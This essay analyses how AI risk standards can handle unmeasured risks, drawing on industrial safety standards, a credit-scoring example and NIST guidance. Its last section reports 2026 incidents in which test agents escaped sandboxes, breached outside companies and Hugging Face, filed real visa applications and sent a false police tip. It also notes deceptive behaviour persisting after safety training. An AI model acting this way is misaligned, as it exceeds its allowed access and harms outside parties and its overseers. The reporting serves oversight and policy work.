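Insurers can check a model of flood risk against the record of floods. Jackson and colleagues explain that nobody can check models of catastrophic AI risk this way, because the catastrophes have not happened and the near misses are poorly documented. Assessors can test how much an estimate changes when they alter one assumption, but a stable estimate can still be wrong.

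The biology trial is a rare case in which forecasts can be compared with an outcome. In a companion study, biology experts and superforecasters predicted how many participants would complete the three central tasks.

| Group | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12.0% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27.0% | 5.2% |

The forecasts were too high by a factor of almost two for the first group and about five for the second. Forecasters expected about 21 of the 77 AI users in the second group to finish, and four did. The researchers had assumed even higher rates when they planned the trial, 18.8% for the first group and 40.4% for the second. But growing cells was much easier for novices than the researchers had expected.

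The forecasters may have predicted the effect of AI better than the table suggests. They expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. They were clearly too optimistic about novices, but the trial was too small to show whether they were also wrong about how much AI helps.

There is more evidence about consistency, and it is not encouraging. In the 2022 tournament on human extinction, the AI experts' answers differed by a factor of 48, even excluding the highest and lowest quarters. Jackson and colleagues recommend that several teams build separate models of the same risk and compare them, as climate scientists do. If the results differ, the teams can look for the assumption responsible. Agreement would be reassuring only if the teams had not all made the same mistake, such as treating connected links as independent.

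Assessors could also test their models one link at a time. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a model's estimates with the results of randomised trials before adding those results to the model. For this to work, assessors would have to write down their forecasts before each trial, as the forecasters did for the biology study. If they overestimated novices' success by a similar factor in ten such trials, they would have good reason to scale down their next estimate. One trial, with nine finishers, is not enough evidence to determine how much to scale it down.

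## What can a standard require when no estimate exists?

Estimates of AI risk may improve as researchers run more trials, but companies are releasing products now. Engineers in older industries have faced a similar problem for decades. They could not calculate how often a flawed design would fail, so their standards set rules for the design process.

### Design faults without failure rates

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety* that the standard treats worn-out parts differently from faulty designs.

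A valve sticking because of corrosion is a random hardware failure. Engineers can count such failures across thousands of similar valves, so the standard sets numerical targets for them. Each safety function gets one of four levels. For a function that works continuously, the highest level allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and the lowest allows one in 100,000.

A systematic fault is a mistake in the specification or design that makes a system fail under particular conditions. The ILO Encyclopaedia gives a certain combination of inputs or some feature of the environment as examples of such conditions. If a programmer types "below" instead of "above", every copy of the program has the fault and will fail when those conditions arise. Nobody can look up how often this happens, because the mistake is unknown.

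For systematic faults, IEC 61508 sets requirements for the work, which become stricter at higher levels. At every level, teams must document each step of development. Breaking the specification into a hierarchy of smaller requirements is "highly recommended", meaning a team may skip it only if it explains why. A related standard for the process industry requires a plan that lists the analyses and tests, when they will happen and who is responsible. Independent assessors review the system before it starts up and again at regular intervals, for example every five years.

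The aircraft industry's software guidance, DO-178C, takes a similar approach. As quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), it warns that developing software to a given level does not imply a failure rate. It also does not recommend any method of predicting one, because no method available at the time gave trustworthy results.

Engineers disagree about whether software has a measurable failure rate. Some argue that it does, because software meets troublesome inputs at random. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for software at its highest safety integrity level. Daniels and Tudor reply with the example of a program that counts its own runs but can count only to 65,535. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run, so its past success cannot be used to predict the failure.

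### Three billion hours of testing

Even if software does have a constant failure rate, testers usually cannot show that the rate is extremely low. A system that fails once in a billion hours on average has a probability of e^(−T/1,000,000,000) of running for T hours without failing. To be 95% confident that a system's true rate is no higher than one failure in a billion hours, testers have to run it without a failure until that probability drops to 5%, which takes about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. An annex to IEC 61508 gives the same figure for its highest level.

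Testers running 1,000 copies side by side would still need 340 years, and they would have to start again after any failure or change to the software.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA in 1993. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running ten copies would wait about 114,000 years on average to see one failure.

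Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the wait enough, because each remaining bug tends to appear less often than the one before. Butler and Finelli applied a standard model of this process to six experimental programs. Even for the program that improved fastest, finding the last bug that mattered would have taken about 45,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

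A popular AI model could accumulate 3 billion hours of use in a month if 100 million people each used it for an hour a day. But those hours come after release, when failures can hurt people, and they are evidence of safety only if somebody notices the failures. They are also weak evidence of how the model will respond to attackers, who look for inputs that ordinary users never type.

### Layers of protection in nuclear power

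Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of a disaster but do not rely on the estimate alone. Everett and Dezfuli (2018) explain in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that a calculated risk includes only the known causes of accidents. These may be a small fraction of all the causes, especially for a new system, so the calculated risk tends to be too low.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this completeness uncertainty. Its draft guidance covers both phenomena that nobody has recognised and known factors that have no agreed method of analysis. These known factors are very close to what this debate calls unmeasured risks. The later version of the guidance includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action among the ways to deal with them.

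The older answer is defence in depth, which means several layers of protection. Designers try to prevent accidents, stop the ones that begin, contain the ones they fail to stop, and plan for evacuation. In *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes two views of how many layers a nuclear plant needs.

In what the committee calls the structuralist view, some layers of protection are compulsory regardless of the estimated risk. A reactor needs a containment building and an emergency plan even if analysts think it will almost certainly never use them. In the rationalist view, extra layers make up for weaknesses in the analysis, so a plant needs more of them where the analysis is poor. A rationalist could conceivably accept a reactor without a containment building if the other evidence were good enough.

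The committee uses fire to show how the rationalist approach works. Analysts know how often fires start in nuclear plants, but they have to guess how many will be large and close to critical cables. The committee therefore suggests strict rules and regular inspections for areas near those cables. The analysis leaves out smoke, so regulators may also require barriers that stop it from spreading. Regulators can set both requirements without knowing the probability of the accident.

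But the committee wrote mainly because it thought people were misusing defence in depth. Officials had cited it to delay both rules for digital control systems and changes that quantitative analysis supported. In some cases it had made regulation too burdensome. The committee wanted regulators to show, with numbers where possible, that each layer was necessary and to say how much protection would be enough. Relying on layers had also left some significant accident sequences unnoticed until engineers began to calculate risk for the whole plant. A standard that relied on precautions and gave up on estimates would repeat that mistake.

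### Where the comparison with AI fails

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still current, does not permit AI in safety systems. Lundteigen gives several reasons. Engineers normally write down what a safety system must do, but much of an AI system's specification is implicit in its training data. They also cannot review a trained model line by line, and its behaviour in unfamiliar situations is hard to predict.

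Engineers had similar doubts about ordinary software in the 1980s, when programmable controllers began to replace electrical relays. They worried that software was less transparent, that faults could stay hidden for years and that people could change it too easily. Industry groups developed safer methods during the 1990s and published IEC 61508 in 1998. Methods for AI might develop the same way, but the earlier methods depended on people being able to read the program.

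Process rules work best when people know which activities catch which mistakes. If two engineers read the same code, one of them will probably spot that "below" should be "above". AI developers have no equally dependable way to find or remove a tendency to deceive. In the experiment that NIST's draft profile cited, deceptive behavior persisted after standard safety training. A rule requiring safety training may therefore achieve much less than one requiring code review.

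The process in IEC 61508 also starts with drawing a boundary around a piece of equipment, such as a tank and its pipes, and listing what can go wrong inside it. A general-purpose model has no clear boundary, since the same model may write poems in one company and approve invoices in another. Layers of protection may also be weaker for AI. A fault in a reactor's cooling pump does not crack the concrete around the reactor, but if a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, both may overlook the same thing.

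A chemical plant usually has a safe state, which its safety system is designed to reach. Switching off an AI system is safe only if people can still do the work without it. A hospital whose doctors have lost their skill at reading scans could not safely switch off the AI that reads them.

Standards for AI can use the same structure as standards in older industries, including written reasons, independent review, monitoring and layers of protection. But the AI industry does not yet have the decades of experience that give those industries confidence in each step.

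### Clauses that work without an estimate

The voluntary *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* adapts NIST's framework for developers of large, general-purpose models. Barrett, Newman and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of California, Berkeley, published version 1.1 in January 2025.

The Berkeley profile is firmer than NIST on unmeasured risks. In MEASURE 1.1 and MEASURE 3.2, NIST asks organisations to document these risks and consider tracking them. The Berkeley profile's guidance on those sections tells developers to track important identified risks "even if they cannot yet be measured". One of its examples is a model with badly specified objectives, one of the misalignment risks that NIST left out of its Generative AI Profile.

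Tracking is also one of nine high-priority steps that Barrett and colleagues treat as minimum expectations. Developers should incorporate each step when they decide whether to go ahead with a major stage of development or deployment. Decision-makers therefore learn about unmeasured risks, although they still have to judge how much those risks should count.

A committee could turn this approach and the older precedents into six requirements:

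1. The organisation shall record each significant risk that it does not measure, its reasons, and any metric that it considered and rejected.
2. It shall name a proxy for the risk and state what the proxy leaves out, or explain why it found none.
3. It shall apply affordable controls that reduce the harm whatever its probability.
4. It shall state in advance which results or events will make it review the risk, and which will make it stop using the system.
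5. It shall name one person who is responsible for the risk and set a date for the next review.
6. It shall report incidents and near misses to the relevant authority and to the system's supplier within a fixed period.

NIST advises organizations to justify each decision not to measure, and IEC 61508 requires a team to explain why it skipped a highly recommended step. The record of reasons combines the two. It takes little work, and it stops a company from leaving the row blank without explanation.

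A proxy is useful only if people remember what it leaves out. Recording those omissions next to the score makes a manager less likely to assume that a model that passed the biology test cannot contribute to an attack.

A standard can require AI controls that help no matter how likely a failure is, as a containment building does at a nuclear plant. Barrett and colleagues mention independent audits, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and staged release, among others. Staged release can work without an estimate. Suppose a developer expects 10 million users and releases a model to 100,000 of them first. If the model has an unknown flaw that harms one user in 10,000, about 10 people will be harmed in the first stage, and the developer can fix the flaw before it harms 1,000. But if the flaw harms only one user in a million, there is about a 90% chance that nobody in the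 first stage will be harmed, and the developer will probably release the model to everyone.

Companies need to put triggers in writing before the results arrive. A company that has already announced a launch date will find reasons to discount a worrying result. The standard should distinguish triggers for review from triggers for stopping. A review trigger can be sensitive because a false alarm leads only to a meeting, but a stopping trigger should require stronger evidence.

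Named owners and dates come from the planning rules in process-industry safety. They matter more for unmeasured risks, because people won't be reminded of the risk by a monthly figure.

Incident reporting is the requirement most likely to make the others unnecessary, because it could eventually provide the missing estimate. A company that sees two near misses a year cannot tell whether that is typical, but a regulator that receives reports from 200 companies can start to calculate a rate. Some details in the reports could help attackers, but Barrett and colleagues say that developers can responsibly omit security vulnerabilities from public documents, especially if auditors or similar bodies can see them.

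An auditor could check most of these clauses in an afternoon. Judging the quality of the proxy and the choice of controls would require an assessor who understands the system, and two assessors might disagree.

### Which unmeasured risks should qualify?

A company cannot apply six clauses to every imaginable harm. Lundteigen describes a traditional way of defining risk by three questions, which Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981: what could go wrong, how often does it happen, and what are the consequences? For an unmeasured risk, people have no good answer to the second question, but they can often answer the other two. A committee could build four tests from this.

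The test of a stated mechanism, which comes from asking what could go wrong, requires somebody to describe step by step how the system would lead to the harm. Cohere complained that studies of autonomous models often lack this description, and a standard can reasonably require it.

When no one can estimate how often a harm will occur, a standard can use precursor evidence instead, such as a near miss, a run of complaints, or a laboratory test in which the system carried out one of the steps toward the harm. NIST applied a similar criterion when it limited its Generative AI Profile to risks with an empirical evidence base.

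The answer to the question about consequences determines severity. California's law on frontier models already uses this kind of test, with thresholds for casualties and property damage. A general standard would need lower thresholds and a separate scale for harms such as being wrongly refused credit.

The cost test comes from the reactor committee's complaint about excessive burdens. It should determine which controls a company applies, but not whether it records the risk, because recording a risk costs little.

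| Risk | Mechanism | Precursor evidence | Severity | A first control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors lose skill at reading scans | They stop practising | Many open the AI's reading before the scan | Missed tumours | One day of unaided reading a year for each doctor |
| AI-assisted biological attack | A model helps someone through difficult laboratory steps | Tests of the model's capabilities | Mass deaths | Vetting of users who want advanced help with biology |
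| A $1 trillion catastrophe of no particular kind | None stated | None | Extreme | Nobody can name one |

A sensible rule would always require a mechanism, plus either precursor evidence or extreme severity. The doctors' loss of skill and the biological attack both qualify, but the unspecified catastrophe does not, however large the number attached to it, because nobody has explained how it would happen. If somebody did, the company would have to record the risk and look for evidence, but would not have to buy expensive safeguards until it found that evidence. The rule would also admit a harm from *not* releasing a model, if somebody named the disease and explained how the model would help to cure it.

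These tests can exclude real risks. A neglected harm could fail because nobody has looked for precursor evidence. No risk can pass the mechanism test before somebody has thought of it, so prompt injection would have failed in 2019. A standard therefore also needs some open-ended testing that is not tied to any entry in the register.

### A lender whose competitors use the same model

Suppose five lenders serve one region and all buy the same credit-scoring model. Each lender refuses 10% of the applicants who would have repaid.

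If the lenders made their mistakes independently, an applicant who would have repaid would have a 0.1⁵ chance, or one in 100,000, of being wrongly refused by all five. If the lenders all follow the shared model exactly, they will wrongly refuse the same people, and the chance is one in ten. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, because lenders add their own rules.

No lender can tell which situation it is in, because its own error rate is 10% either way and it does not see its competitors' decisions. Like the bank in the earlier loan example, it also cannot observe the 10% directly.

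Aerospace engineers met this problem when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking the majority output. The calculated reliability was excellent as long as the versions failed independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Rarer joint failures can escape testing altogether. If they happen once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will most likely reveal none.

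The shared model passes all four tests. The mechanism is clear, complaints provide some precursor evidence, people can lose access to credit entirely, and some controls are cheap. Barrett and colleagues also list correlated bias and discrimination among the factors that can make a harm significant, severe or catastrophic. A lender's entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Every lender in the region refuses the same creditworthy people. |
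| Mechanism | Five lenders use one scoring model. If it underrates people with irregular incomes, all five refuse them. |
| Why we have not measured it | We do not have our competitors' decisions, and we do not know which refused applicants would have repaid. We considered a survey of refused applicants but expected too few replies. |
| Evidence so far | The supplier confirms that four competitors use the model. Last year 11 people complained that at least three lenders had refused them for the same reason. |
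| Severity | High for the applicant, who may be unable to borrow anywhere. We do not know how many people this affects. |
| Proxy | The share of our refused applicants whom a second, differently built model would approve. The proxy misses mistakes that both models make. |
| Controls | A loan officer reviews each case in which the models disagree. Refused applicants can submit further evidence of income. |
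| Trigger for review | The models disagree on more than 15% of refusals in a quarter, or five people complain of multiple refusals in a quarter. |
| Trigger for stopping | A shared test shows that all five lenders refuse more than 2% of a sample of good borrowers. We then stop automatic refusals, and loan officers decide those cases. |
| Owner and next review | Head of credit risk, 1 March 2027. |
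| Reporting | We send confirmed cases to the supplier and the financial regulator within 30 days. |

The controls are affordable. If the lender refuses 2,500 people a year and the models disagree about 10% of them, reviewing those cases for half an hour each would take a loan officer 125 hours a year. The lender would also have to pay for the second model. Stopping automatic refusals would take ten times as much staff time, about 24 hours a week, which is a good reason to require stronger evidence before stopping them.

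The shared test needs someone with access to all five lenders. The regulator could send each of them the same 1,000 files from past borrowers who repaid. If each lender refused about 100 and their mistakes were independent, the chance that even one file would get five refusals would be about 1%. If 60 files got five refusals, the rate would be 6%, well above the stopping trigger, and the regulator would then have a measurement of the risk. The sample would still be imperfect because it would include only people who had once been approved for a loan.

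The standard should also require the supplier to tell customers how widely their competitors use the model and to help run the shared test. Barrett and colleagues say that an organisation should take responsibility for an assessment if it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. The supplier knows who its customers are, but each lender may not, so a standard that applied only to lenders would leave this risk with the companies least able to investigate it.

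The obvious remedy is to require lenders to use different models, but the shared model may be the best one on the market. If the alternatives wrongly refused 15% of good applicants instead of 10%, but their mistakes were independent, the chance that five lenders would all refuse the same good applicant would fall from as much as one in ten to about one in 13,000. Regulators would have to choose between fewer mistakes overall and fewer people whom every lender turns away, and they should probably run the shared test before choosing.

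### Do process clauses reduce harm?

The lender could fill in every row of this entry and change nothing. It could choose a second model that almost always agrees with the first, set its triggers so high that nothing reaches them, and have the head of credit risk sign the page once a year, and an auditor would still find the file complete. People who want to limit standards to measurable harms could fairly ask for evidence that such files protect anyone.

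The most encouraging evidence comes from aviation. Daniels and Tudor report that after nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C, no aircraft in passenger service had been destroyed because software developed to DO-178B failed to meet its requirements. They put the number of commercial jets then in service at about 27,000.

That is an impressive record, but it does not show how much of the safety came from the guidance. Aircraft also have backup systems and trained pilots, and there is no comparable fleet whose software developers ignored the guidance. Tudor also has a commercial interest as an employee of D-RisQ, which makes a verification tool that the article recommends. Daniels and Tudor acknowledge Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 view that this approach to approving software "falls far short of providing the assurance needed", but they think three decades of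 service have since strengthened the case for it.

The exceptions are more instructive for AI. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw after its software delayed the systems that slow the aircraft. The requirements allowed those systems to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software followed its requirements and pushed the nose down after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor conclude that the main weakness is in the requirements.

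Process rules in aviation have therefore been good at making software match its specification but much worse at catching a dangerous specification. Many unmeasured AI risks come from the specification itself. The lenders' model may do exactly what the supplier designed it to do, and the harm comes from five companies using it at once. For these risks, a clause that brings in outsiders to question the system's purpose is probably more useful than another clause about documentation.

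Some experimental evidence also suggests that careful checking finds mistakes. In 2018 a group at Warwick University planted 48 errors in the designs of six automotive functions. Three people checked the designs independently, one by reading them, one with a commercial tool and one with D-RisQ's tool. According to Daniels and Tudor, all three approaches found all 48 errors, and D-RisQ's tool also found one that nobody had planted. It was 60% to 80% faster. But the trial compared ways of checking only with one another, not with doing no checking, and engineers already knew how to look for the kinds of errors that were planted.

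Process standards for AI are too new to have a service record like aviation's, but researchers could test them by adapting the Warwick trial. They could give 20 lenders a scoring model with a planted flaw, have half of them follow the six clauses, and count how many in each group found the flaw and acted on it. A trial this small could reveal only a large difference between the groups, but it would take a large difference to justify making the clauses compulsory.

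A committee could also ask companies to record each time an entry changed a decision. If a lender kept 40 entries for three years and none led to a new control, a delayed launch or a withdrawn system, its triggers were probably too lax or its entries too trivial. The committee should then tighten or drop the clauses responsible. This check works for harms that happen often, such as wrongful refusals. It is much less informative for rare disasters, because a safeguard against them can be worth having even if it is never needed, like most reactors' containment buildings.

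## What happened when AI agents began to act outside their instructions?

During 2026, AI agents that developers were training or testing reached the systems of outside organisations without permission, sometimes months before the developers noticed. In October, NIST and two US security agencies published guidance on such incidents. MIRI and researchers at GovAI had raised risks of this kind with NIST in 2024, when NIST chose to leave speculative risks out of its Generative AI Profile. These events are a rough test of whether it is better to wait for evidence or act on a warning.

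### The incidents

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack in an environment that is meant to be cut off from the internet. It switches off certain safeguards so that the results reflect what the models can do. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that agents in these tests had reached the web by 26 May and that an internal team noticed.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, where they downloaded source code. In its technical report, OpenAI describes their actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, carried out most of the actions. The company admitted that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

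*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website. In May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

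In another test in July, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September. The police learned of it in early October and criticised the delay.

In a December TechRadar article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions by agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, and reported that about half of these incidents reached an outside party. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. The co-founder's own tally is over 80 incidents, though a security company has a commercial interest in a high figure.

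### Ten voluntary practices

In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It put a senior defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for reporting them. A day later, on 16 October, NIST published its guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

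NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, although companies that deploy such agents may also use them. The practices fall into five stages:

1. Prepare: limit what agents can do, and rehearse the response to an incident.
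2. Detect: watch for unexpected activity, and check that the monitoring works.
3. Respond: preserve the evidence and stop the activity.
4. Recover: verify the controls before any agent resumes work.
5. Report: tell the affected parties and the government, and share information publicly.

The agencies tell developers to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". NIST was now planning for agents that routinely break through weak controls, little more than two years after it had left the risks of more advanced systems out of its profile.

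A developer can follow most of these practices without knowing how likely an incident is, but someone still has to decide whether to run the agents. According to the National Law Review, the developer's leaders should start or resume work only when they are satisfied with the level of risk, and should document whatever risk remains. As in NIST's main framework, the developer decides how much risk to tolerate.

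The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its AI reasonably, even though the agencies say they are not giving legal guidance. A developer whose agent breaks into another company's systems in 2027 will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in.

### What counts as a control incident?

NIST and the other agencies define a "control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and they define the task or keep humans in charge of it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The event counts as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created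 a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the trouble, whereas earlier definitions focused on harm to the system. CISA's first exercise on AI incidents, as SecurityWeek reported, covered events that jeopardise an AI system, the systems it enables or creates, or the information stored on them. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a NIST presentation from May, likewise gave a working definition in which AI is the victim or target. The visa applications would not have fitted either definition, because nobody had attacked the model.

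The definition is easier to understand when applied to particular events.

| Event | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| A model files real visa applications instead of practice ones. | Control incident |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment, and a monitor stops it in time. | Control near-miss |
| An attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and an agent obeys it. | Neither, though it may be a cybersecurity incident |
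| A billing chatbot quotes the wrong price. | Neither, because the chatbot made a mistake within its task |

The omission in the third row is important. Companies and researchers sent NIST comments on agent security in March 2026, and the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) identifies hidden instructions of this type as the threat they most agreed on. It is reasonable to count these cases separately, since an agent that an attacker has tricked needs a different remedy from one that strays by itself. But the number of control incidents will then understate how often agents cause harm.

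The co-founder of Mitiga also complains that the guidance is written for AI developers, although about half of the incidents reached organisations that were not running the agents. The guidance is indeed written for developers, but the agencies tell them to notify every party whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those that were not its final target.

### From a definition to a rate

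Nobody could have stated the probability of a control incident in 2024, and there is still no reliable estimate. But once control incidents are defined, developers can start counting them. Suppose one developer records 12 control incidents in 100,000 test runs, and another records 6 in 20,000. The second developer has half as many incidents but a rate two and a half times as high. Each rate is also a first estimate of the probability of an incident in that developer's next test run.

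The comparison is possible only if both developers count in the same way and publish the number of runs. Under the October definition, the 20 visa applications could count as one incident, two (one for May and one for August) or 20. The agencies also do not say how large an action must be to count as "significant", and they list severity scores as future work. Differences in counting might explain part of the gap between 30 disclosed accounts and a tally of more than 80.

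The number of incidents a developer counts also depends on how carefully it looks for them. If the first developer had been catching only half of its incidents and then installed monitors that caught them all, its count would rise from 12 to 24 even if its agents behaved the same. A regulator that punished the increase would give developers a reason to look less carefully.

Near-misses help because they usually outnumber incidents. Suppose a developer records three incidents and 60 near-misses in a year, adds a safeguard, and then records one incident and 30 near-misses over the same number of runs. If the safeguard had no effect, chance alone would produce a drop in incidents at least this large about three times in ten, but such a drop in near-misses only about once in a thousand. The developer therefore has good evidence that the safeguard reduces near-misses long before it has enough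 incidents to judge by.

This calculation assumes that the events are independent, which will often be false. At OpenAI, agents communicated with one another during the tests, so a single weakness could produce dozens of near-misses in an afternoon. The safeguard might also prevent only the near-misses that would not have become serious anyway. And a rate for this year's agents may not apply to next year's, particularly if developers keep training models to be more persistent.

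Companies that avoid writing down dangers for fear of lawsuits may also hesitate to supply these records because, as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor could use a candid report. Reporting to NIST and the NSA is voluntary unless other laws require it, and the developers with the most embarrassing near-misses have the most reason to keep them private.

### What NIST plans next

On 2 November, NIST published Internal Report 8621 on its 14 May workshop about AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the report, says the report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

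ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants found that ordinary security monitoring may miss an agent's unauthorised actions. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can respond differently to similar conditions. Participants recommended common formats for reports and consistent terms for classifying incidents. McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, told the workshop that common data fields were needed, and distinguished between accidents, attacks on AI systems and deliberate misuse.

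NIST's main plan is to update SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans to set up a community of interest where organisations can share lessons, and to do more work on logs and evidence. More complete logs would make incidents easier to investigate, but workshop participants warned that fuller logs could expose sensitive information.

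NIST has set no deadlines for any of this. It has said that later phases of its work may address agents further. In December, the co-founder of Mitiga was still waiting for guidance written for the businesses that use agents.

### Did waiting work?

The October guidance is a good example for people who prefer to wait. It appeared about three months after the attack on Hugging Face, so it could be based on real events. If NIST had defined an AI incident in 2024, it might have copied the cybersecurity definition, with AI as the target, and developers would have spent two years counting the wrong incidents.

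But NIST had started work well before July 2026. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the agency add AI to existing guidance on incident response, and ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented the October practices as progress on that recommendation. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for the May workshop, quoted the plan's call for "prudent planning" in case AI systems fail. NIST also scheduled workshop sessions on responding to misuse and malfunction. The guidance came almost 15 months after the Action Plan, and the agencies could finish it quickly after the attack partly because they had begun preparing beforehand.

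Other people had also described the problem before July:

- *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) named evasion of human control as a possible threat, while judging that AI systems of the time probably did not threaten national security.
- In March 2026, NIST (2026) recorded repeated calls for guidance on monitoring incidents after AI systems are deployed.
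- Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, had published a framework for responding to AI incidents. It warned that existing guidance did not adequately cover "uncontrollable abnormal behavior".
- CISA, the NSA and Australia's signals intelligence agency had issued a safety warning about AI agents, according to TechTarget.

The case for acting earlier is strongest for the weeks between May and July. OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet without permission, which would probably count as a control incident under the October definition. If the definition and a reporting channel had existed in May, OpenAI might have alerted NIST, which might have alerted other developers. Anthropic and Google could then have checked their own tests, and Anthropic might have found the first visa applications before its model filed more in August.

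Each of those steps is uncertain. OpenAI's staff noticed the activity in May without any official definition, so the company already had the information. It could have read voluntary guidance and still carried on testing. Anthropic did not detect the false police tip for 72 days, and a definition would not have helped it report something it had not seen. TechRadar's contributor traces some of Anthropic's other incidents to a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, which left test machines connected to the internet. A checklist might have caught that mistake, but the two companies might also have completed it without noticing the misunderstanding.

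To find out whether guidance prevents incidents, researchers would need to compare developers that adopted such practices early with developers that did not, but four companies are too few for a reliable comparison. Comparing the years before and after October 2026 would not answer the question either, because developers that follow the guidance will look harder for incidents and probably report more of them at first.

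People can also disagree about how well the 2024 warnings matched the events. Agents that attack a company to pass a test fit MIRI's description of misalignment. GovAI's researchers listed loss of control, but OpenAI and Anthropic stopped their agents after finding the problem. Someone who expected a permanent loss of control could fairly say it has not happened.

Even a perfect match would be only one successful prediction, and people remember the warnings that came true. Suppose NIST needs one year of an employee's time to write guidance on each risk someone raises. If one warning in three comes true, each useful document takes three years of work, which is little compared with the harm from a serious attack. If only one in 200 does, NIST would need a much larger staff or a better way to choose which risks to cover.

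Nobody knows what share of predicted AI risks later occur, but researchers could begin to estimate it from the public comments that NIST received in 2024. They could list every risk named in the comments and ask people who had not seen the comments to check which ones have since occurred. Some of the others may occur later, so the researchers would have to repeat the check every few years.
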